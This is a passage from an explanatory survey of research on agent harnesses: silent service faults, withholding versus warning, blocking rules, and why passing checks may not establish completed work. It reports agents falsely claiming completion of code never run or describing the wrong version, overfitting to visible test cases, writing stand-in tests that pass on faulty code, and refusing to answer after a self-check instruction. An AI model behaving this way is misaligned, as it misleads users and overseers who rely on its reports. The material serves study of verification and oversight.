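Blocking didn't help without the extra queries, because a wrong count looks like any other number. Confident closing language swayed Advani's judges, but this judge had no closing message to read and still couldn't identify the bad counts.

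Advice was just as ineffective with the extra queries. The judge flagged 82.4% of runs with a fault, but the agent still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the flagged runs. The judge also flagged 13.9% of runs without a fault. The count identity checks for faults without a model and raised no false alarms in tests on fault-free queries.

### Silent faults in 15 public services

Dip and colleagues sent requests with deliberate mistakes to 15 public research services to see whether real services fail this way. Ten ignored at least one plausible but wrong filter name and returned the unfiltered count with a success status. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 records, about 691 times the correct count of 4,225. Three services ignored a filter if its value contained a typo. Of the 14 services they could test for page limits, six returned fewer records than requested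 without an error. Overall, 11 of the 15 had at least one of these faults. The probes did not measure how often agents trigger these faults.

Agents then received documentation for nine of the services with one filter name slightly wrong. Without a guard, the seven open models gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs and a correct one in 3.5%. With SilentGuard, 21.3% of runs gave a wrong count and 69.5% a correct one. The parameter check alone did just as well, with 21.0% wrong and 70.8% correct.

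This recovery came mainly from the parameter check rather than from withholding results. The check raised an error before the call ran, where the failure would otherwise have gone unreported, and the agent then corrected the filter name. This result supports the view that the harness should report failures to the agent, at least when the agent can fix them. By contrast, when the harness only withheld counts that stayed the same after a filter value was changed, 17.8% of answers were wrong but just 25.7% were correct.

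The parameter check can't help if a parameter's name is valid but its value isn't. In another test, the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife observations, gave the wrong date format. With the parameter check alone, all answers were wrong. SilentGuard reduced the share of wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% were correct, and the agent gave no count in the rest.

### Three GPT-5.6 models

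Larger models also repeated wrong counts. Dip and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on the benchmark of 36 questions:

| Wrong answers under a fault | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warning | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning and permission to give no count | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| SilentGuard | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

A warning was nearly enough to prevent wrong answers from Sol, which had the highest rate of them without one. Terra and Luna often ignored the warning, even when they were allowed to give no count. Future models may all respond like Sol, which would weaken the case for withholding results, but three models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

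The researchers also told the three models to run the count check themselves. On average, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but correct answers on tasks without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because the models refused to answer.

Warnings also seemed to do harm on tasks without a fault. Sol's correct answers fell from 98.6% to 77.8%, but were 100% with SilentGuard. The drop is hard to explain because the check should not have produced a warning on those tasks. The runs took place on an internal platform at the drug company Genentech, where all three researchers are affiliated, and company policy bars them from releasing the logs. Other researchers therefore can't find the cause or recount the answers.

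### Correct answers that withholding removes

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by giving no answer. Under the six faults, correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and 95.8% of runs ended without a count. Most of the lost correct answers probably come from the fault in which the service ignores "not". Without a guard, only 6.2% of answers were wrong under that fault. It often leaves the requested count intact but breaks the check's own queries.

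After settling the design, Dip and colleagues wrote six more faults and ran the harness on 216 queries without a model. The table also includes automatic repair, in which the harness recalculates a suspect count from other queries and releases the new number if it passes its own check.

| Harness | Wrong | Correct | No count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 132 (61.1%) | 84 (38.9%) | 0 |
| SilentGuard | 53 (24.5%) | 41 (19.0%) | 122 (56.5%) |
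| Automatic repair | 102 (47.2%) | 79 (36.6%) | 35 (16.2%) |

All 53 wrong answers under SilentGuard came from faults that the count identity couldn't detect. SilentGuard withheld 122 counts, of which 79 were wrong and 43 were correct. So an "exact" check can reliably detect that a service is inconsistent, yet about a third of the counts it rejects can be correct.

The effect was similar when the answer was a list of records. On faults that the researchers had not used in the design, SilentGuard reduced the share of wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%, but it also reduced the share of correct ones from 56.7% to 7.1%. Checks on the returned records can expose a record that doesn't belong, but not one that the service left out.

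### Automatic repair

Automatic repair looked better than withholding on the original faults. It gave 57.3% correct answers and 3.0% wrong ones, while SilentGuard gave 2.4% correct answers. But the alternative queries had been chosen with those faults in mind. On the six new faults, repair released 49 wrong numbers marked as verified. When part of a divided database failed to respond, repair gave 34 wrong counts out of 36, while an unguarded harness gave 20.

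A user can't distinguish such a number from a good repair, and the label discourages them from checking it. Repair is therefore safest when the harness can confirm the exact fault, such as a misspelled filter name. Otherwise, the harness should at least label the new number as an estimate.

### Blind retry

Withholding a result also makes little sense if the fault will be gone a second later. The simplest alternative is blind retry, in which the harness sends every call twice and keeps the second result without checking either. Dip and colleagues tested blind retry on ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tool workflows. SilentGuard had only learned checks there, so it repeated suspect calls and warned the agent.

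| Result | Blind retry | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, fault on the first call only | 60.4% | 47.6% |
| Tasks solved, fault on the first two calls | 56.0% | 46.4% |
| Tasks solved, fault on every call | 27.0% | 24.4% |
| Wrong answers on real services with a wrong filter name | 89.5% | 21.3% |
| Repeated bookings, payments or messages per run | 2.36 | 0.24 |

Blind retry did best on brief faults because it doesn't have to detect them. It barely helped with a misnamed filter, which the real services ignored every time. Its worst effect is in the last row, since a customer who pays twice is worse off than one who receives no answer. The study didn't test blind retry limited to calls that read data.

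The researchers wrongly predicted that SilentGuard would match or beat blind retry on brief faults. This was one of 13 failed predictions among the 39 they wrote down before their planned experiments. Publishing all of them makes the favorable results more credible.

### Risk against coverage

A harness that withheld every answer would give no wrong ones, so counting only wrong answers doesn't show what users lose when answers are withheld. Dip and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of runs in which the user gets an answer, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Both depend on how often faults occur. The next table applies their rates to 1,000 invented runs, 250 of which have one of the six original faults.

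| Harness | Coverage | Risk | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 90% | 24.6% | about 680 | about 220 |
| Judge that sees the extra queries and advises | 91% | 24.0% | about 690 | about 220 |
| SilentGuard | 67% | 3.3% | about 640 | about 20 |
| Automatic repair | 80% | 3.9% | about 770 | about 30 |

Compared with no guard, SilentGuard produces about 35 fewer correct answers and about 200 fewer wrong ones, so most of the drop in coverage comes from wrong answers. Automatic repair looks best here only because it was built for these faults.

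The right choice also depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If each correct answer gains one point and each wrong answer loses λ points, SilentGuard scores higher than no guard on runs with the original faults when λ exceeds 0.2. It scores higher than automatic repair on those faults only when λ exceeds 43.6, but on the six new faults the threshold is 0.8. This scoring doesn't penalize unanswered questions. In a hospital, a missing dose can be dangerous too, so the scoring would need a penalty for not answering.

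The extra queries also take time. A run with a fault took 9.2 seconds without a guard, 18.9 seconds with SilentGuard, and 47.2 seconds with the advising judge.

### The case for warnings

*Outcome Monitors*, by Panthi and Abdelfattah, argues for leaving the decision to the agent. When a result fails one of their detector's learned checks, the harness keeps the result and adds a note with the broken property and a list of tools that could help. The agent may ignore the note, so a false alarm adds some distracting text but doesn't remove good data or block any action.

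On 80 difficult ToolMaze workflows, the note raised the share completed from 10.9% to 28.1% across two DeepSeek and two Qwen models. In 62 pairs of runs, only the agent with the note succeeded, and in seven, only the agent without it did. In simulated retail conversations, the note raised the task completion rates of two DeepSeek models by 14 and 12 percentage points.

The note seems to have helped because it listed recovery tools. Without the list, the note had no measurable benefit, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. More detail about the fault made no detectable difference. Dip and colleagues similarly found that naming recovery tools reduced wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 37.2%.

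The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In ToolMaze, 91.5% of the notes listed at least two possible next steps, so the agent could often get the right value elsewhere. The catalog in Dip's benchmark had no second source, and the best response was usually to give no count. The learned checks also flagged only 3.5% of its faulty runs, so agents rarely received a note. Another difference is that an agent can complete a task despite bad data. In a separate *Outcome Monitors* test, a corrupted value spread to later steps in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace it, and about two thirds of those runs still passed.

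Warnings can also do harm. In 114 pairs of ToolMaze runs without a fault, adding the warning helped the agent complete five tasks it had otherwise failed, but caused it to fail five others. On 80 new workflows with learned checks, which were fallible, Dip and colleagues measured 32.1% success with withholding and 33.5% with warnings. That small difference is little evidence for either approach, though it makes warning a reasonable default when a check may be wrong.

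A harness can also combine the two approaches by removing the bad value and still listing other tools. SilentGuard's design includes such a list, but the list had little chance to help on the count benchmark.

### Rules that block an action

The same choice arises when an agent is about to break a rule. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared two levels of enforcement on seven models that had to call tools in a prescribed order. The milder version blocked a forbidden call once with a warning, but let it through if the agent repeated it. The stricter version kept blocking the call and ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

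The milder version improved compliance for five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score, for example, rose from 0.596 to 0.867 on a scale from 0 to 1, but was only 0.530 under the stricter version. In the published scores, three models did worst when the harness could end the run, because they lost the chance to correct themselves. Agents rarely insisted on a blocked call, so one firm interruption was usually enough. However, the tools only did arithmetic, and Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a real transaction halfway can itself cause damage.

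Blocking can also help if the agent is told why and allowed to try something else. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this in simulated airline conversations, using four rules written in code to reject bookings, cancellations and other changes that broke airline policy. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. One rule was right all 161 times it blocked an action, but another was right in only 5% of its blocks. A developer should therefore measure each rule's accuracy separately before letting it block anything.

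### Experiments that would settle the matter

Nobody has yet compared warning and withholding with everything else held equal. Such an experiment would give both groups of agents the same check, recovery tools and permission to give no answer, but only one group would see the suspect value. Half of the tasks should have a second source for the right value. The check should also raise false alarms at several known rates, because withholding does the most harm when the rejected value was correct. If newer models respond to warnings as Sol did, the two groups should give about the same number of wrong answers, and warnings would be preferable because agents could still see correct values that the check flagged by mistake.

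Developers also need to know how often results are wrong in normal use. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested a model that reviewed the end of each retail conversation and could withhold the outcome. It withheld 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones. At those rates, withholding is worthwhile if accepting a wrong result does more than about a fifth as much harm as withholding a correct one. But about 60% of the results in this test were wrong. If only 5% were wrong and the reviewer's error rates stayed the same, it would stop about 30 wrong results in every 1,000 and withhold about 165 correct ones. Accepting a wrong result would then have to do more than five times as much harm as withholding a correct one for withholding to be worthwhile.

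Their reviewer also acted only after the agent had finished, so it could withhold the report of a refund but could not stop the refund. An experiment on writes would need to compare having the harness intervene before the change, after it with a way to undo it, and only in the final message.

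## What a passed check establishes

Suppose the agent corrects its source list, report.html passes the script for the 12-document report, and the harness delivers the file. The user will probably assume that the report is finished. But the script established only that one version of the file met certain conditions when the script ran. Four gaps can separate that result from finished work:

| Gap | Example |
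|---|---|
| The check covered another version. | The agent rewrites the paragraph on document 3 after the file has passed. |
| The check covered only part of the task. | The script compares the source list with the log, but not the findings with the documents. |
| The check tested a stand-in for the requirement. | The script accepts 2,000 bytes as a sign that the report has content. |
| The check did not run. | The hook that starts the script crashes, and the harness lets the agent finish. |

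Models that review work have the same gaps as scripts. Each gap needs its own fix, so adding more tests doesn't help if the existing ones never ran or ran on an old file.

### Reports about code that never ran

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents ("builders") create, extend or improve other agents in 25 tasks. The builders could try their work on a few visible cases. The harness then froze the resulting agent and tested it on hidden cases.

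For the tasks of creating and improving agents, the researchers compared 61 final reports with what the builder had done, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received. They counted a claim as unsupported only if the builder's own records contradicted it, so a failure on the hidden cases didn't count against a report.

| Final report | Number | Contradicted by the records |
|---|---|---|
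| Claimed completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

Four of the nine vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output for both visible cases. The delivered file differed from every version the builder had run, so no run supported that claim, though the program may have worked.

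A report can also describe a different version from the one delivered. GPT-5.5 reported improvements to input handling and file writing that it had made in its fourth round. But the harness had selected the third round's version because it scored higher, and in that version the file was still identical to the one the builder had started with.

The records contradicted none of the 21 admissions, which is encouraging, but with so few reports the true rate of contradictions could still be as high as about 13%. A report that admits failure also contains fewer claims that the records could contradict. A team with limited time could reasonably check claims of completion first, though Replit's false claim that a rollback was impossible shows that reports of failure need checking too.

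### Checks that cover part of the task

In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) examined why repairs by coding agents passed their tests. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2 24B, made 118 repair attempts on 31 software tasks. Gao counted a completed repair as supported only if two named checks passed on the exact final version, during the run and again after the agent stopped, so a pass on an earlier version was not enough. Gao then varied the code and the tests to find out what the passes established.

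In one task, both models changed how pytest, a testing tool for Python, retrieves recorded warnings. Their patch passed both named checks, but it matched only the exact warning type requested, so a request for any warning failed even though one had been recorded. In another task, Qwen fixed the order of database records sorted by their main identifier and passed all six final checks, but it broke the documented order of related records. The projects' existing tests detected both errors, so running more of them would have been enough.

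A check can also cover the right function under the wrong conditions. Gao tested a known defect in zstd, a compression library. In the old version, an operation that should not request any memory requested four bytes the first time it decoded an empty input. It requested none after a warm-up, so a check that warms up the program first would pass despite the defect.

In AgentSWE, scores on the visible cases were a poor predictor of scores on the hidden ones. Eleven attempts to create an agent ended with a visible score of at least 90 out of 100, but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of these agents recognized requests by phrases from the two visible cases and ran queries written for those cases. It failed all six hidden cases, five of them within a hundredth of a second because it didn't recognize the request.

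### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

In one of Gao's cases, the agents had to fix a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Programs often hold output in memory before sending it on, and a command called flush sends it immediately. The flush command of one Django component had no effect on the output underneath.

The test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text and then checked whether the underlying output had received a flush at any point. Qwen's patch left the flush command broken but triggered a flush after every write, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes before calling the command, the patch failed. The patch also caused a crash with outputs that can't flush, which had worked before.

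The correct repairs could pass for an unrelated reason too. They still passed when Gao removed the flush command from the test, apparently because Python flushes an output when it discards the object.

Agents also create their own stand-ins. Gao searched published benchmark submissions for test scripts that agents had written to check their repairs, and confirmed five that simulated part of the real software. All five passed on both the repaired code and the original, faulty code, and none of the repairs met the real requirement. In two cases, the agent submitted its work after the simulation succeeded. A harness can catch such scripts by running them on the original code first, because a test that passes before the repair can't show that the repair worked.

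### Checks that never ran

An agent's change can disable the tests meant to judge it. In one Django task, Devstral used an undefined name in a function that the test program calls when it starts. The program crashed before it reached either named test, but Devstral still claimed to have fixed the problem. In a pytest task, Qwen deleted a return value that pytest needs at startup, though it didn't claim to have finished. When Gao restored only that value, three control tests passed and the test for the original defect failed, which showed that the defect was still there and the crash had hidden it.

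Gao records such results as "unknown" instead of "failed", because the test never examined the repair. A harness that treats "no failures reported" as a pass would accept both patches. Some programs report success even when nothing has run. Gao tested a helper script from the open-source project Superpowers that could end with the message "all tests clean" when a program it needed was missing and no test had started.

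These cases show that all of this can happen, but not how often. Gao chose tasks that suited the question, used two fairly small models and designed many of the follow-up tests after seeing the repairs.

### Correct facts and wrong verdicts

Even when the right check runs on the right version, somebody has to interpret the output. Gao tested this step separately by giving models records of test runs and asking them for the facts and a verdict.

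In one condition, a Qwen3 model reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses. Of those 40, it gave the correct verdict in 32 and wrongly declined to decide in the other eight. A model can therefore read a test log correctly and still fail to draw the conclusion the log supports.

The opposite happened in a second experiment with 128 planned responses. The models delivered 122 verdicts, all correct, but 16 of these responses misreported the facts and another 11 claimed more than the evidence allowed. An evaluation that scored only the verdicts would have missed these errors, although more than a fifth of the delivered responses would have misinformed a reader.

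The experiments covered only 13 and nine task groups, with repeated runs on each, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern. When the rule is simple, such as "pass if all five tests ran and succeeded", code should compute the verdict from the test results. If a model has to explain a result, developers should separately grade the explanation's facts, its verdict and how broad its claims are.

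### How reliable an agent's own pass is

Agents that work in a command line nearly always check their work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, three times each. For each run, they found the point where the agent first had a complete solution, then examined what it did next. Running the program, testing it, compiling it or inspecting a file counted as verification, even if the check covered only one requirement, but a statement such as "looks correct" did not.

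To check whether the solution was correct at that point, they replayed the agent's commands in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official test. The table shows averages over the ten models.

| Measure | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% | 98.05% to 100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.43% | 48.92% to 71.53% |
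| Correct solutions that passed the agent's check | 90.25% | 86.75% to 93.11% |
| Passed solutions that were correct | 51.52% | 29.75% to 67.32% |
| Exposed errors that the agent went on to repair | 49.36% | 23.65% to 75.68% |

Nearly four in ten wrong solutions therefore passed the check. A pass was weaker evidence than this miss rate suggests, because only 31.93% of the first solutions were correct. As a result, about half of all passes were false, which agrees with the formula for the share of passing work that is wrong.

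A stronger model's pass was more trustworthy because more of its first solutions were right. About half of GPT-5.5's first solutions were correct, compared with 12.02% for the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B. Of the solutions that passed each model's checks, 64.21% of GPT-5.5's were correct, compared with 29.75% of Qwen's. GPT-5.5's checks exposed a smaller share of its wrong solutions, 49.60% compared with 69.75% for Qwen. The errors that remain in a strong model's work may be harder to find.

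These rates describe only the first round of checks. After further checks and repairs, the average share of correct solutions rose to 57.34%. The 61.43% may overstate how often agents recognize errors, because an error counted as exposed if it was visible in the output, even if the agent didn't notice it at first. Three models labelled the runs. When Luo and colleagues compared the labels with 20 runs checked by people, the individual models were fully correct on 77% to 87% of them. All the runs used the same harness.

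### Training on a stronger model's checks

Luo and colleagues then tried to teach smaller models to check better. The small model works until it has a complete solution, then a stronger model, GLM-5.2, takes over to test and repair that solution. If the final result passes the official test, they train the small model on the stronger model's part of the run. The small model therefore learns to check for the kinds of mistakes it makes.

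| Tasks solved on TerminalBench 2.1 | Before training | Trained on the stronger model's whole runs | Trained on its checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.59% | 27.72% | 36.33% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.44% | 55.06% | 63.30% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.20% | 45.32% | 49.81% |

The method also did little harm on a different software repair benchmark, where scores changed by −2.20 to +4.27 percentage points. Training on whole runs lowered scores by 6.40 to 25.87 points.

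Better checking explains only part of the gain. On average, the models' first solutions improved by 5.50 points before any final check, and the improvement they made after that grew by another 7.24 points. The second figure reflects both finding and repairing errors, so it doesn't show how much more a user can trust a passed check.

### A runtime with thousands of passing tests

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes failures in a continuously running system whose checks passed for months. The system, Wu's personal assistant, has about 40 scheduled jobs that collect information and send messages to its owner. It had 4,286 unit tests, which each test a small piece of code, and 827 governance checks, which test whether the code and settings follow fixed rules. From April to June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automated indicators showed no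 problem. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live environment behaved differently from the development environment. | 1 | A text tool on the live machine stopped at invalid characters and disabled a monitoring script for seven days. |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption. | 4 | A component searched for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days. |
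| Software hid an error or removed its cause. | 5 | An exhausted usage quota reached the owner only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". |
| A model turned an error into plausible text. | 4 | The assistant reported a crisis at a technology company that had not happened. |
| Nobody carried out a required step, or a diagnostic tool failed. | 8 | A finished analysis job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. |

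In the case of the invented crisis, a malformed character cut off a request, and the server returned an error. A script wrote the error message to the same channel as its results, so the harness stored the message as data. A second model, assigned to find themes in the data, found error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to its owner as a routine update. Wu calls this failing plausibly. The most important fix was to send error messages to a separate channel.

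People discovered about 70% of the incidents by noticing something odd in the assistant's output. Wu also examined the first 15 incidents and found that the governance checks in place at the time could not have fully prevented any of them and could have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the checks missed the problem because nobody had thought to test for that kind of failure. Checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from happening again.

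This is an account of one system by its own author. Wu classified the incidents together with Claude, which also helped to build the system and write the paper, and no independent person reviewed the labels. The study includes only failures that the automated checks missed, so it can't show how many failures the checks caught. It also excludes any failure nobody has noticed yet.

### Breaking the system on purpose

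After these incidents, Wu required proof that every new check could fail. A developer introduces the fault the check should detect, confirms that the check reports it, and then undoes the change.

This practice exposed 67 governance checks that had been running empty code for months. The program that ran them looked for their code in one field of a settings file, but the code was in another. An empty program never fails, so they all passed. Nobody noticed until a new check still passed after a developer broke what it was supposed to protect. The same practice exposed checks that searched the project for a phrase and found it in their own code.

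Developers can test the script for the 12-document report in the same way, on a copy of the run. They can delete the successful read of document 3 from the log, replace report.html with last week's file or remove one entry from the source list. Each time, the script should report a failure and identify the right problem. They can also prevent the script from starting and check whether the harness still delivers the report.

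Testing a check with deliberate faults proves only that it detects the faults somebody thought to introduce. The Django flush test failed on the original code and passed on the correct repair, as it should, but still accepted Qwen's patch. Wu also tested 16 scenarios of deliberate damage, ten based on past incidents and six on suspected blind spots. The checks detected all 16 only after the first results had led to new checks.

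### Checks that reject correct work

A failed check can be as misleading as a passed one. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, tests whether models can repair 500 real software problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the remaining problems, since OpenAI selected the ones with many failures.

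The benchmark also makes some models look better than they are. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix for some problems, which suggests that the models had seen the solutions in training. A model's score may therefore be too low because of bad tests or too high because the model memorized the solutions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that advice too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the problems arise because the tasks come from real software projects, which makes them too strict, too vague or misleading for a model. For example, a test written for one repair may require a function name that the task never mentions, so a different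 but equally good repair fails. The analysis company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

False rejections do more harm when an agent has to continue until it passes, because it may replace a correct solution with one that satisfies the faulty test. False rejections also distort research. Several experiments on agents' checks, including Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a separate critic, use SWE-bench Verified to decide which repairs are correct, so small differences in their results may be due to faulty tests.

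Developers should therefore test a check on good work too, as they should with reviewing models. The best examples are several correct solutions that different people wrote independently, because a test that is too strict will often accept the solution its author had in mind and reject the others. For the 12-document report, the examples should include one that honestly marks two documents as "not obtained".

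### What a verdict should record

A bare "pass" doesn't show any of the four gaps. Luo and colleagues' instructions to the stronger model are a good basis for a fuller record. Under these instructions, evidence counts only if it comes from a check that ran to completion on the real final work, after the last relevant change and under conditions that match the intended use. The command, the input and the observed result must be visible.

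Five fields are enough to record this. In the example, the agent marked documents 7 and 9 as "not obtained", and the report passes the script's check.

| Field | Entry for report.html | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Fingerprints of the delivered file, the script and the list of required outputs | Whether anyone changed the report or the check afterwards |
| Scope | File size and date, 12 source entries compared with the harness log, 14 links | Which parts of the task the check covered |
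| Conditions | Started by the harness after the agent stopped, with the complete log and internet access | Whether the check had what it needed |
| Result | Pass. All checks ran, all 12 entries matched the log and all 14 links led to existing pages. | What the check observed and whether it ran in full |
| Not tested | Whether the findings match the documents, and whether each document arrived complete | What a person or another check still has to examine |

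The scope should describe the test, not the requirement it represents. "The file has at least 2,000 bytes" is accurate, while "the report has enough content" would hide the fact that only the file's size was tested. The result should include the number of checks that ran, so that a run with no checks doesn't look like a successful one.

The last field is the hardest to fill in, because a script can't list problems that its author never considered. The harness can start from the user's request and list in that field every requirement that no check covers. The message to the user can then be specific: "The report covers 10 of the 12 documents and gives the reasons for the two that are missing. Nobody has compared its findings with the documents."
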